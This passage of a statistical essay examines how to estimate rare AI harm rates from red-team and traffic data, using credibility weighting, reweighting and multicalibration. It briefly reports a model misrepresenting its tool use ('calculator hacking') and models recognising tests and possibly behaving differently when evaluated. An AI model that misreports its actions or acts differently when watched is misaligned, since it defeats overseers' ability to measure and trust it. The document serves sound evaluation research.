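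The method also forecasts aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output among n prompts. For a rare harm this is about 1 − e^(−nr), where r is the harm rate, so an evaluator could calculate r from the forecast. At 20 per 100,000, for example, the aggregate risk over 10,000 prompts is 86%. But forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test prompts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, although many of the probabilities were far smaller than those considered here. A forecast for one subgroup would also depend on that subgroup's ten riskiest test prompts, and it assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution. A developer could use the forecasts to decide which subgroups to sample more heavily, but an error that large makes them unsuitable for reporting rates.

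## Why does a red-team set not behave like insurance experience?

Many developers have no large labelled sample of traffic for small subgroups, but they often have a red-team set. Each of the Bühlmann-Straub assumptions fails for red-team data, so grouping it by language or topic and applying the same formulas would produce numbers that only look like credibility estimates. Collecting more red-team data fixes only some of these failures.

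### No exposure to divide by

An insurer counts every policy-year, including the many without a claim, so claims divided by policy-years give a claim rate for the drivers it covers. In a red-team set, testers chose each input because it might cause harm. The number of prompts reflects the testers' effort, so dividing successful attempts by it gives their success rate, which doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

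Suppose all harm comes from users who ask for it, and a model complies with 10% of such requests in each of two languages. These requests make up 0.2% of traffic in the first language and 2% in the second, so the harm rates are 20 and 200 per 100,000. A red-team set consisting only of such requests gives a harm rate of 10% for both languages. If the testers add an equal number of requests that the model always refuses, both rates drop to 5%, although neither the model nor its users have changed.

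Finding no harm in a red-team set has the same limitation. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no harm in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts drawn the same way. It gives no bound for deployment traffic, because the harm may lie in inputs that users often send but the test set rarely contains. An evaluator needs a further assumption to apply the test result to deployment.

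Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attackers' messages. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle this.

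### Twenty variants of one attack

Testers often find a template that works and then vary the wording or the request. These variants are not independent. With m variants per template and a correlation of ρ between their labels, the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and 1,000 prompts are worth about 95 independent ones.

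Measured correlations are often lower, but they still reduce the effective sample size considerably. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues say that collections of attack prompts often cluster around known vulnerabilities. They grouped prompts with similar meanings and concluded that the usual methods can overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

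Their correction also gives each cluster equal weight, which lowered one model's estimated success rate on one attack from 31% to about 26%. Neither figure is more correct as a harm rate, because there are no traffic data on how common each kind of attack is.

Ignoring the dependence distorts credibility weighting more than the smaller effective sample suggests. Suppose each language has 200 prompts built from ten templates, the average success rate is 10%, and the true success rates have a coefficient of variation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5 within templates, Z should be about 0.35, but an evaluator who treats the prompts as independent will typically get 0.94. The between-group variance estimator subtracts too little noise and counts the rest of the spread as real differences between languages, so the estimates hardly shrink.

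The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is a test described in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each. The card gives the number of prompts that led to a harmful response (four), but not the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so estimating a deployment rate requires the number of harmful responses. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

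### Stopping at the first success

A tester who has broken a safeguard has little reason to break it again. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each tester stops at the first one. One tester in ten succeeds immediately and records a success rate of 100%. Others take 20 or 30 attempts. If p is the true success rate, the average of the testers' personal rates is

p / (1 − p) × ln(1/p)

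For p = 0.1 this is 26%, more than two and a half times the true rate. Pooling the counts removes the bias if there are many testers. A hundred testers will make about 1,000 attempts to get 100 successes, a rate of 10%.

But a small subgroup may have had only one or two testers, and with two, the pooled rate still averages about 17%. If there are at least two successes, leaving the final one out of both counts gives an unbiased estimate, which is (s − 1)/(n − 1) for s successes in n attempts. This requires a log of failed attempts, which a collection of successful prompts doesn't have.

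Stopping at the first success also links a sample's size to its risk, which credibility weighting assumes are unrelated. If the success rate is 5% in one language and 20% in another, testers need an average of 20 attempts to succeed in the first and five in the second. With a hundred testers in each, the pooled rate is 200 successes in 2,500 attempts, or 8%, while the average of the two languages' rates is 12.5%. The riskier language also gets less credibility, so its estimate is pulled more strongly toward the mean. With the same average and spread as in the template example, k is 35, so Z is 0.13 after five attempts and 0.36 after 20.

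### When effort follows harm

Testers may do the opposite and concentrate on a weakness once they have found one. Suppose a team tries 100 independent prompts in each of 20 languages. In 18 of them the success rate is 5%, but in two it is 40%, so the team writes another 900 prompts for each of those two. The pooled success rate is then 23%, while the plain average over languages is 8.5%.

The pooled rate is a poor reference value. With these success rates, k is about 6, so a new language with no successes in ten prompts has a Z of 0.62. Its estimated rate is 8.8% if the reference value is the pooled rate and 3.2% if it is the plain average. Weighting by Z instead of by exposure lowers the reference value to 8.7%, which largely solves this part of the problem. The actuarial section suggested the same weighting for another reason.

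But even that mean is too high for the lightly tested languages, whose success rate is 5%. In this team's data, a small sample is itself evidence of low risk. In another team's data, it might only mean that nobody on that team spoke the language, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of prompts.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations with new models. Unlike red-team prompts, these conversations were not chosen for their potential to cause harm. A GPT-5 model graded each new reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the use of tools. After each release, they applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates.

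About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 from each of three earlier deployments. The researchers fixed their final predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The other comparisons were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a prediction of about 7 or 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

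To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect replica of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Sampling real conversations therefore solved most of the selection problem, and what remained was largely the engineering problem of matching the live product.

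The replay was not clearly better than assuming nothing would change. The previous model's rate was the better predictor in 9 of 20 categories, and the replay's average score was no better. The replay was more useful where rates did change, coming closer than the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories that moved by a factor of at least 1.5. An old rate is therefore a sensible reference value for categories that are likely to be stable.

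Even real traffic doesn't have the constant harm rate that the credibility model assumes. In the typical category, harm rates varied more during one AI model's deployment than between one model and the next, although Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

The study also measured whether a model could distinguish tests from real use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Those evaluations included exam questions, coding tasks and tests for scheming. If a model also detects red-team prompts and behaves differently on them, the success rate measured there will be a wrong estimate even for identical requests from real users.

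### One model, two very different rates

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They come from real users, so they should resemble traffic more closely than attacks that testers invent. Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.4's results on them alongside its production rates for nine categories. The last column is the ratio of the two rates.

| Category | Production, per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts | Ratio |
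|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 61 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 331 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | 146 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.9% | 182 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,234 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 3.4% | 276 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0% | – |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0% | – |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 351 |

The two columns rank the categories in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, so the selected prompts carry some information about which harms are common but little about how common they are. Violence is two and a half times as frequent as sexual content on the Challenging Prompts, but one eighth as frequent in production.

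No single scale factor converts one column into the other. Dividing by 61 gives the right rate for sexual content but a rate for violence that is 20 times too high. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, any factor gives zero. A separate factor for each category wouldn't be stable across models either. For sexual content involving minors, the ratio was about 375 for GPT-5, 930 for GPT-5.1, 125 for GPT-5.2 and 276 for GPT-5.4.

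Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, fitting a line on log scales to the three earlier models' results in each category and using it to convert GPT-5.4's Challenging Prompts score into a production rate. Seven of the nine estimates were within a factor of about two of the actual rate, which is better than the raw ratios would suggest. The other two were far too low, at 0.7 per 100,000 instead of 11.4 for non-violent wrongdoing and 0.1 instead of 4.6 for extremism. An evaluator could not have told from the estimates alone which two were far off.

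Single factors are nevertheless in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a gender-bias test of more than 600 prompts, chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and reports the test result divided by 10. That may be adequate for tracking one kind of bias from model to model, but the table gives little reason to trust such a factor across categories.

The nine rows are kinds of harm, not subgroups of inputs, so an evaluator comparing languages would need the same pair of measurements for each language.

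### A mild bias that more labels did not remove

Weaker selection than this can also ruin an estimate. In Kawano and colleagues' biased PRISM samples, described at the start, preferred responses were 0.54 times as likely to appear as rejected ones. When they sampled 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03, yet the resulting bias was about as large as in a typical opt-in online survey.

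More labels didn't help because the biased sample contains too few preferred responses. As given earlier, preferred responses have an average rating of 82 and the others 54, so if about 40% of all responses are preferred, the true mean is about 65. In the biased sample only about 26% are preferred, so its mean settles near 61, however many responses it contains.

Doubling a random sample from 10% to 20% of PRISM lowered the direct estimate's typical error from 2.5 points to 1.7. If the estimate also had a constant bias of nearly four points, a 95% interval would contain the true mean about two thirds of the time with the 10% sample but only about 40% of the time with the 20% sample, because the extra data would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

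Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem, because it uses the same biased sample to estimate the error in a model judge's scores. An evaluator also can't detect the problem from the labels alone, which is why Kawano and colleagues recommend probability samples.

If a harm is rare and harmful outputs are r times as likely to enter the sample as harmless ones, the observed rate is about r times the true one. Selection as mild as in the PRISM experiment would turn a true rate of 20 per 100,000 into an observed rate of nearly 40. The ratios for the Challenging Prompts correspond to values of r from about 60 to more than 1,000.

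### When attack success rates can be compared

A developer may only need to know whether a new model resists attacks better than the old one, not its rate of harm in deployment. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from production and from human red-teamers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when such comparisons are sound.

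They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, an evaluator must specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals to consider, and what the attacker may do. Comparing two attack success rates is then sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if the prompts and the judge actually measure those probabilities, which they call measurement validity.

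Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The study generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the two success rates measure different things.

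Chouldechova and colleagues then ran tests on Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as they made the sampling more random. With very random sampling, they succeeded at least once on 83% of harmful requests by sending each request 50 times without a jailbreak. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge.

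The same mistake is easy to make with subgroups. Suppose testers try each goal once in English and 50 times in Swahili, and every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The share of goals with at least one success would be about 2% in English and 64% in Swahili. If instead attempts always succeeded on 2% of the goals and never on the rest, that share would be 2% in both languages. The average chance per attempt is 2% in both cases, so an evaluator can't convert between per-attempt and per-goal success rates without knowing how the chances vary between goals.

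A measurement can be invalid because the prompts aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for prohibited political activity. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven and harmless for two. The judge's errors can also bias a comparison between systems. If two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, their measured rates can be 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to identical outputs and found that, in one comparison, the choice of evaluator changed which model looked more robust.

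A comparison on one fixed set, with the same number of attempts and a judge checked on both systems, can meet both conditions. It then supports a conclusion about those attacks, but that conclusion may not extend to ordinary use. Of 13 cases in which a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven, and the replay predicted it in 12. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six failures were for extremism, where they gave 0% for every model while the production rate rose, fell and rose again.

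### Failures that random sampling would miss

Red-teaming is still the better way to discover rare and severe failures. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it calls the method a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement. A random sample will probably miss a jailbreak that works every time but that hardly anyone uses, while a tester who thinks of the technique can find it in one attempt. The current rate may also understate the danger, because a jailbreak that nobody uses today can spread within days.

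Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof". One reproducible example is enough to show that a failure is possible, without a denominator, independence or a stopping rule.

A failed attack can also be strong evidence of safety if the attack usually succeeds against dangerous models and rarely against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If "dangerous" means a harm rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" means 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 independent prompts that produce no harm. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

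A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a test is informative. Testers also need to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with the dangerous capability but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against those models.

### Why shrinkage leaves the bias in place

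Shrinkage reduces noise by averaging, which works because random errors in different subgroups tend to cancel. Selection errors needn't cancel. Let b be a subgroup's selection bias, meaning the gap between its red-team rate and its deployment rate p that would remain with unlimited prompts. If the reference value comes from the same red-team set, it contains the average bias b̄ as well as the true mean m. The credibility estimate is then off on average by

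Z × b + (1 − Z) × (m + b̄ − p)

If the bias is the same in every subgroup, Z × b and (1 − Z) × b̄ add up to b, so all of the bias remains whatever the value of Z.

If the bias differs between subgroups, the formula treats those differences as differences in risk. Suppose 20 languages all have a deployment rate of 20 per 100,000, but the testers are more skilled in some than in others. Their success rates average 10% across the languages, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. With 1,000 independent prompts per language, Z is 0.97, so the credibility estimates reproduce the differences in skill almost exactly. More prompts bring Z closer to 1.

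A reference value from deployment traffic would help, because the part of the estimate that comes from it is free of selection bias. The evaluator would first rescale the red-team rates to the right overall average, and then give each one less weight than the usual formula does:

Z = τ² / (τ² + β² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true deployment rates, β² is the variance of the bias that remains after rescaling, and σ²/n is the sampling noise on the new scale. The formula assumes that the remaining bias is unrelated to the true rate. If β² is as large as τ², Z can't exceed one half, however many prompts the testers write.

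An evaluator can't estimate β² from the red-team results, because they show only the combined spread of risk and bias. To separate the two, the evaluator has to measure at least some subgroups both ways, as Williams and colleagues did for nine categories of harm.

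## Can reweighting or multicalibration carry red-team results over to ordinary use?

If testers sent the wrong mix of inputs, an obvious remedy is to correct the mix afterwards by weighting some results more than others. Survey statisticians do this with volunteers, who seldom resemble the whole population. *Adaptive Exchangeability* (Li, 2022) lists weighting and regression as common approaches.

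Weighting corrects for covariate shift, which means that some inputs become more or less common while the probability of harm for any given input stays the same. The weight for an input x is the density ratio:

w(x) = p_traffic(x) / p_test(x)

An input that is three times as common in traffic as in the test set gets a weight of 3. On average, the weighted test labels then give the deployment harm rate:

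E_test[w(X) × Y] = E_traffic[Y]

Reweighting red-team results to match ordinary use requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the traffic must have some chance of appearing in the test set. If a kind of input had no chance of being in the test set, no weight can correct for its absence.

### Reweighting a red-team set

Suppose half of a red-team set is adversarial prompts and half is plain ones, while only 0.1% of deployment traffic is adversarial.

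| Inputs | Share of test set | Share of traffic | Weight | Harm rate | Contribution to deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 4% | 0.004% |
| Plain | 50% | 99.9% | 1.998 | 0.1% | 0.0999% |

The raw harm rate in the test set is 2.05%. The reweighted rate is about 0.104%, and 96% of it comes from the plain prompts.

In a set of 1,000 tests, the 500 adversarial prompts should produce about 20 harmful outputs, which hardly affect the estimate. The 500 plain prompts should produce an average of 0.5 harmful outputs. In 61% of such test sets, no plain prompt leads to harm, and the estimate is about 4 per 100,000. If exactly one plain prompt leads to harm, the estimate is about 204 per 100,000. The method is unbiased, but no likely estimate is close to the true rate.

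The red-team results would matter more if plain prompts were much safer. If plain prompts led to harm at a rate of 1 per 100,000, adversarial prompts would account for four fifths of the deployment rate. But 500 tests of plain prompts without harm are consistent with a rate of up to 600 per 100,000, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the rate was as low as 1 per 100,000.

*Learning under Target Shift*, a 2026 paper on density ratios, studies the opposite assumption, that harmful outputs come from the same mix of inputs in both populations and only their frequency changes. This assumption doesn't fit the example either, because adversarial prompts cause 98% of the harmful outputs in the test set and 4% of those in deployment.

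### One predictor for many populations

Reweighting needs a new density ratio for each population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, instead train one predictor f on labelled data from a source population. To estimate the rate in a target population, they average its predictions over unlabelled inputs from there. They call the predictor universally adaptable if this works nearly as well as reweighting for any target. Their theorem has the following conditions:

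- The probability of the outcome for a given input is the same in both populations.
- For every weighting function c in a chosen class, the predictor's weighted average error on the source, |E_source[c(X)(Y − f(X))]|, is at most α.
- The true density ratio w is close to some c in the class, with an average distance of Δ.

The estimate's error then exceeds that of reweighting with c by at most α + Δ. The reasoning is short. By the first condition, the error in the target is a weighted error in the source, which splits into two parts:

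E_target[Y − f(X)] = E_source[c(X)(Y − f(X))] + E_source[(w(X) − c(X))(Y − f(X))]

The first part is at most α in size. The second is at most Δ, because outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1.

Kim and colleagues call the second condition multicalibration but note that it is multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement, extended from subgroups to weights. *HappyMap* (2023) also points out that multiaccuracy is enough.

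For rare harms, α has to be very small. Suppose a predictor assigns adversarial prompts their true rate of 4% and plain prompts a rate of zero. Its average error is 0.05% on the red-team set and 0.0999% under the deployment weights, so it passes both checks with an α of 0.1%. Yet it predicts a deployment rate of 4 per 100,000 instead of the true 104.

### How well the method transferred

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys. They used data on 20,050 people from one survey to predict 15-year mortality among 19,738 people in the other, where the true rate was 17.57%. The table shows the errors in percentage points, both overall and for the youngest adults, whose true rate was 2.23%.

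| Method | Everyone | Ages 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Source survey's own rate | 10.10 | 1.57 |
| Reweighting | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 6.03 |
| Random forest trained on reweighted data | 0.35 | 5.18 |
| Multicalibrated random forest | 0.52 | 1.76 |

Multicalibration halved the random forest's overall error and reduced its error in 11 of 12 demographic groups. But its relative error was largest where deaths were rarest. For the youngest adults, the error was 79% of their true death rate, slightly more than the error from using the source survey's rate for that age group.

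A second test used opt-in and high-quality surveys about voting, with artificially exaggerated differences between the two populations. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased but became very noisy. Trimming the largest weights reduced the noise but added bias. One multicalibrated predictor stayed accurate with moderate noise. Another, which used decision trees to look for errors, did well when a tree generated the shift but badly when a logistic model did, so the class of weighting functions has to suit the actual shift.

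### The theorem for multicalibration boosting

Boosting builds a predictor by adding many small corrections. Ye and Li restate the theorem for multicalibration by boosting. For yes/no outcomes, if w̃ is an approximate density ratio in the class, then

target error ≤ error of reweighting with w̃ + ‖w − w̃‖ + α

where ‖w − w̃‖ is the root-mean-square distance between the two ratios on the source data. They also identify the class more precisely. It includes everything the algorithm can build by adding up its corrections, so small decision trees can cover many shifts that nobody listed in advance.

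The guarantee weakens when most of the target falls in a small part of the source. If the density ratio is proportional to a function h in the class, the error can be as large as α divided by the average of h on the source. Suppose plain prompts make up only 1% of a red-team set but nearly all of deployment. Then h can be 1 for plain prompts and almost zero for adversarial ones, so its average on the red-team set is about 0.01. An α of 10 per 100,000 therefore allows an error of about 1,000 per 100,000 in deployment.

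Subgroup rates need a stronger condition. For the Swahili rate to carry over, the predictor must be accurate on Swahili inputs weighted to match deployment. Accuracy on the red-team set's unweighted Swahili inputs isn't enough, because they may include only a few plain prompts.

In Ye and Li's simulations, corrections barely reduced group errors when the algorithm wasn't given the features that defined the groups. On more complicated shifts, tree-based corrections helped much more than constant or linear ones. These simulations used continuous outcomes, so they don't show how well the method works when only a handful of outputs are harmful.

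### Does a red-team set meet the conditions?

The first difficulty is that the red-team test set may not cover all ordinary traffic. If 1% of traffic resembles nothing in the test set, the harm rate in that 1% could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Even if the other 99% had a known rate of 104 per 100,000, the overall rate could be as high as about 1,100 per 100,000.

Adding another public benchmark may not help much. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from ordinary chat queries. Kaur recommends reporting a test set's distance from each part of the deployment mix, including ordinary use, deliberate attacks and variants such as role-play or encoded requests.

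The density ratio is also unknown, because nobody can calculate the probability that a tester would write a particular prompt. The importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* avoids this problem because both the original and altered models assign a probability to every output. Mixing some of the original model into the altered one also ensures overlap.

An evaluator can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell test inputs from traffic and converting its probabilities into odds. This requires a sample of unlabelled traffic, which outside evaluators often lack. It also works badly when test inputs and traffic are easy to tell apart, because the weights become extreme.

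The test-recognition results of Williams and colleagues suggest how extreme the weights could be. Suppose an evaluator reweighted conventional evaluations using only GPT-5.2's guess about whether each transcript was a test. The 1.1% of test transcripts that looked real would have to represent 94.6% of traffic, so each would get a weight of about 86. A sample of 1,000 test transcripts would then have an effective size of about 12. Capping the weights at 10 would double the effective size, but transcripts that looked like tests would then carry a third of the total weight.

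Coarse features make it less plausible that the harm probability is the same in testing and in ordinary use, while more detailed features reduce the overlap between test inputs and traffic. "Adversarial" is a coarse category, and rewording a single request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the testers' average of 4% may be wrong for the adversarial prompts that users write. Recording the technique, the number of turns and the exact request would make the comparison fairer, but few test inputs would then have a match in traffic.

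### When the harm probability changes

Attackers also adapt. If a new jailbreak raises the adversarial share of traffic from 0.1% to 1% and the success rate from 4% to 40%, the deployment rate rises to about 0.5%. An evaluator who updates the density ratio but keeps the old success rate gets 0.14%, because reweighting accounts for the increase in attacks but not for their higher success rate.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to such changes with weights that depend on the outcome as well as the input. The class of weights must contain, for every target population, the ratio of its joint distribution of inputs and outcomes to that of the source population. If the predictor is exactly multicalibrated over that class, inputs that receive the same prediction have the same harm rate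 in every population.

Such a predictor may not exist, or may be too coarse to be useful. If attempts with the same recorded features succeed 4% of the time for testers and 20% of the time for real attackers, no prediction based on those features can be right for both. The evaluator would need another feature that explains the difference, perhaps the jailbreak technique. Finding one takes labelled data from several populations, such as earlier deployments and red teams with different skills.

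Wu and colleagues' algorithm outperformed existing methods at predicting poverty, income and power consumption. Those tests didn't involve opponents who adapt to the system, and a new jailbreak can create a population of inputs unlike any in the training data.

If both the inputs and the harm probabilities may have changed, unlabelled traffic isn't enough to check the result. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that output a set of possible answers. After such a shift, their reliability has to be measured on the target distribution or justified by a further assumption.

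### Shrinkage toward the wrong mix

In a red-team set, the sparse cells that credibility weighting shrinks most may be the ones that matter most in deployment.

Even light shrinkage can substantially bias the estimated deployment rate. In the example with 500 prompts of each kind, the Bühlmann-Straub formula gives a k of about 26 and a Z of 0.95. The other 5% of the weight goes to the red-team mean of 2.05%, which raises the average estimate for plain prompts from 0.1% to 0.196%. After reweighting, the estimated deployment rate is 0.2%, nearly twice the true rate. Shrinking the many small plain cells of a larger test set would bias each estimate upward, so the errors wouldn't cancel.

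The algorithm of Denuit and colleagues pulls a sparse cell's correction toward a band average, which adversarial prompts may dominate. Its published settings allow a 50% relative error in a cell with a z of 0.1. That error hardly affects the total for the test set, but the same cell could represent most of the ordinary traffic. Running the algorithm to convergence would leave the estimate dependent on half an event.

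Using the deployment-weighted mean as the reference value removes nearly all the bias in the example, but the estimate is still very noisy. Shrinkage can reduce the noise if the reference value comes from other plain inputs. Suppose the previous model's rate on plain traffic is known, and new models' rates vary around it with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The 500 plain tests then get a credibility weight Z of 0.11, and the typical error falls from 141% of the true rate to 47%. Most of the improvement comes from the older traffic data.

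### Combining traffic and red-team data

A probability sample of traffic already has the right mix of inputs, so it doesn't need a transfer theorem. The table compares four ways to allocate 10,000 labels in the example, assuming the evaluator can tell adversarial inputs from plain ones. The errors are relative standard errors.

| Design | Error in overall rate | Error in adversarial rate | Assumes tests match traffic? |
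|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team set, half adversarial, reweighted | 43% | 7% | Yes, for both rates |
| Random traffic sample | 31% | 155% | No |
| 9,500 random traffic inputs and 500 adversarial tests | 32% | 22% | Only for the adversarial rate |
| 9,500 plain and 500 adversarial inputs, all from traffic | 31% | 22% | No |

The last design is the best if the developer can find enough real attacks. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, the developer has to screen about 500,000 inputs to find 500, although people need to label only the selected outputs. Red-teamers can help by identifying the techniques and topics to search for. If only the overall rate mattered, the most efficient split would give adversarial inputs about 60 of the 10,000 labels.

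Red-team data can also train a risk score. The evaluator can use this score to choose which traffic to label, or as the predictor in prediction-powered inference. This is safer than converting attack success rates into deployment rates, because a poor score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the labelled traffic is a probability sample.

A traffic sample can also check a transferred predictor. The predictor that gave plain prompts a rate of zero would predict 0.4 harmful outputs in 10,000 random conversations, but the judge should find about ten, which would expose the error.

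Universal adaptability is more promising when the source is real traffic, such as an earlier deployment or another country's users. In the replay study by Williams and colleagues, changes in users' conversations caused only a small part of the largest errors. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave weaker but still informative predictions, so outside evaluators have an alternative to private logs. The source should be recent, because *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural shifts in prompts were associated with worse performance after deployment.

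Finally, red-team data can support a worst-case bound. If 20 of 500 independent attacks succeed, the 95% upper bound on the testers' success rate is about 5.8%. If real attackers do no better and send 0.1% of traffic, they add at most about 6 harmful outputs per 100,000 inputs. If every attack succeeded, they would add 100. Both figures scale with the share of attacks, so at 1% of traffic they would be about 58 and 1,000.

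## What if the subgroups or the harm labels are uncertain?

Credibility weighting and multicalibration treat the subgroup and harm labels as correct, so errors in either carry over into the estimates. An AI evaluator usually has to guess both labels. A classifier infers the language, the topic or the user's age, and a judge decides whether the output is harmful. Insurers seldom have to guess, since a motor insurer reads a car's age from its registration and counts a claim once it has paid one. Even so, insurance records can be wrong. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) examines American Medicare, where private insurers have an incentive to misreport diagnoses that affect their payments.

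### Misclassified subgroups

Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of traffic and has a harm rate of 200 per 100,000, while everything else has a rate of 20. The classifier recognises 90% of the subgroup's inputs (its recall) and wrongly includes 1% of all other inputs (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 inputs, it assigns 900 to the subgroup correctly and 990 wrongly. The measured harm rate is

(900 × 200 + 990 × 20) / 1,890 ≈ 106 per 100,000

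The error is worse for rarer subgroups. With the same classifier, the measured rate would be 184 for a subgroup with 10% of traffic and 35 for one with 0.1%.

This mixing also makes subgroups look more alike than they are. Let q be the share of inputs classified into a subgroup that really belong to it (0.48 in the example), and suppose the rest have the overall mean rate m. A subgroup with true rate p then has a rate of m + q(p − m) after classification. The between-group variance falls from τ² to q²τ², so k rises to k/q².

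If the classifier identified every subgroup this badly, k would rise from 5,000 to about 22,000, and Z at 5,000 labelled outputs would fall from 0.50 to 0.18. With an overall mean of 20 per 100,000, the average credibility estimate for the subgroup with a true rate of 200 would drop from 110 to 36. This happens because misclassification halves the subgroup's real difference from the overall mean, and the extra shrinkage removes most of what remains.

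All this assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes whether or not an input leads to harm. Epidemiologists call these errors non-differential. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that such errors usually make effects look smaller.

If classification errors depend on the outcome, the measured rate can be too low or too high. Harmful conversations in Swahili might contain more English, and if the classifier recognised only half of them as Swahili, the measured rate would fall to about 63. A topic classifier that reads the answer as well as the question might move harmful outputs from other topics into this one. If it moved a fifth of them, the measured rate would be about 305. Showing the classifier only the input is therefore safer.

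Harmful outputs are rare enough that a person can check the subgroup of every one the judge finds, including those the classifier assigned to other subgroups. For two million labelled outputs at a rate of 20 per 100,000, that takes about 400 checks. The evaluator also needs the subgroup's true size. The classifier assigned 1.89% of traffic to it, and correcting for the known error rates gives (1.89% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 1%. Dividing the number of harmful outputs confirmed to be in the subgroup by its corrected size removes the bias from misclassification. This works for language and topic, which a person can read from the conversation, but the conversation may not reveal the user's age.

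### What proxy groups can guarantee

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study predictors for which the true groups are unknown. They assume that the evaluator has a proxy for each group, such as a classifier's guess, and knows what share e of inputs it misclassifies. They prove that

error in true group ≤ error in proxy group + min(e, √(MSE × e))

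where MSE is the predictor's mean squared error. The bound applies to both multiaccuracy and multicalibration, with errors weighted by group size.

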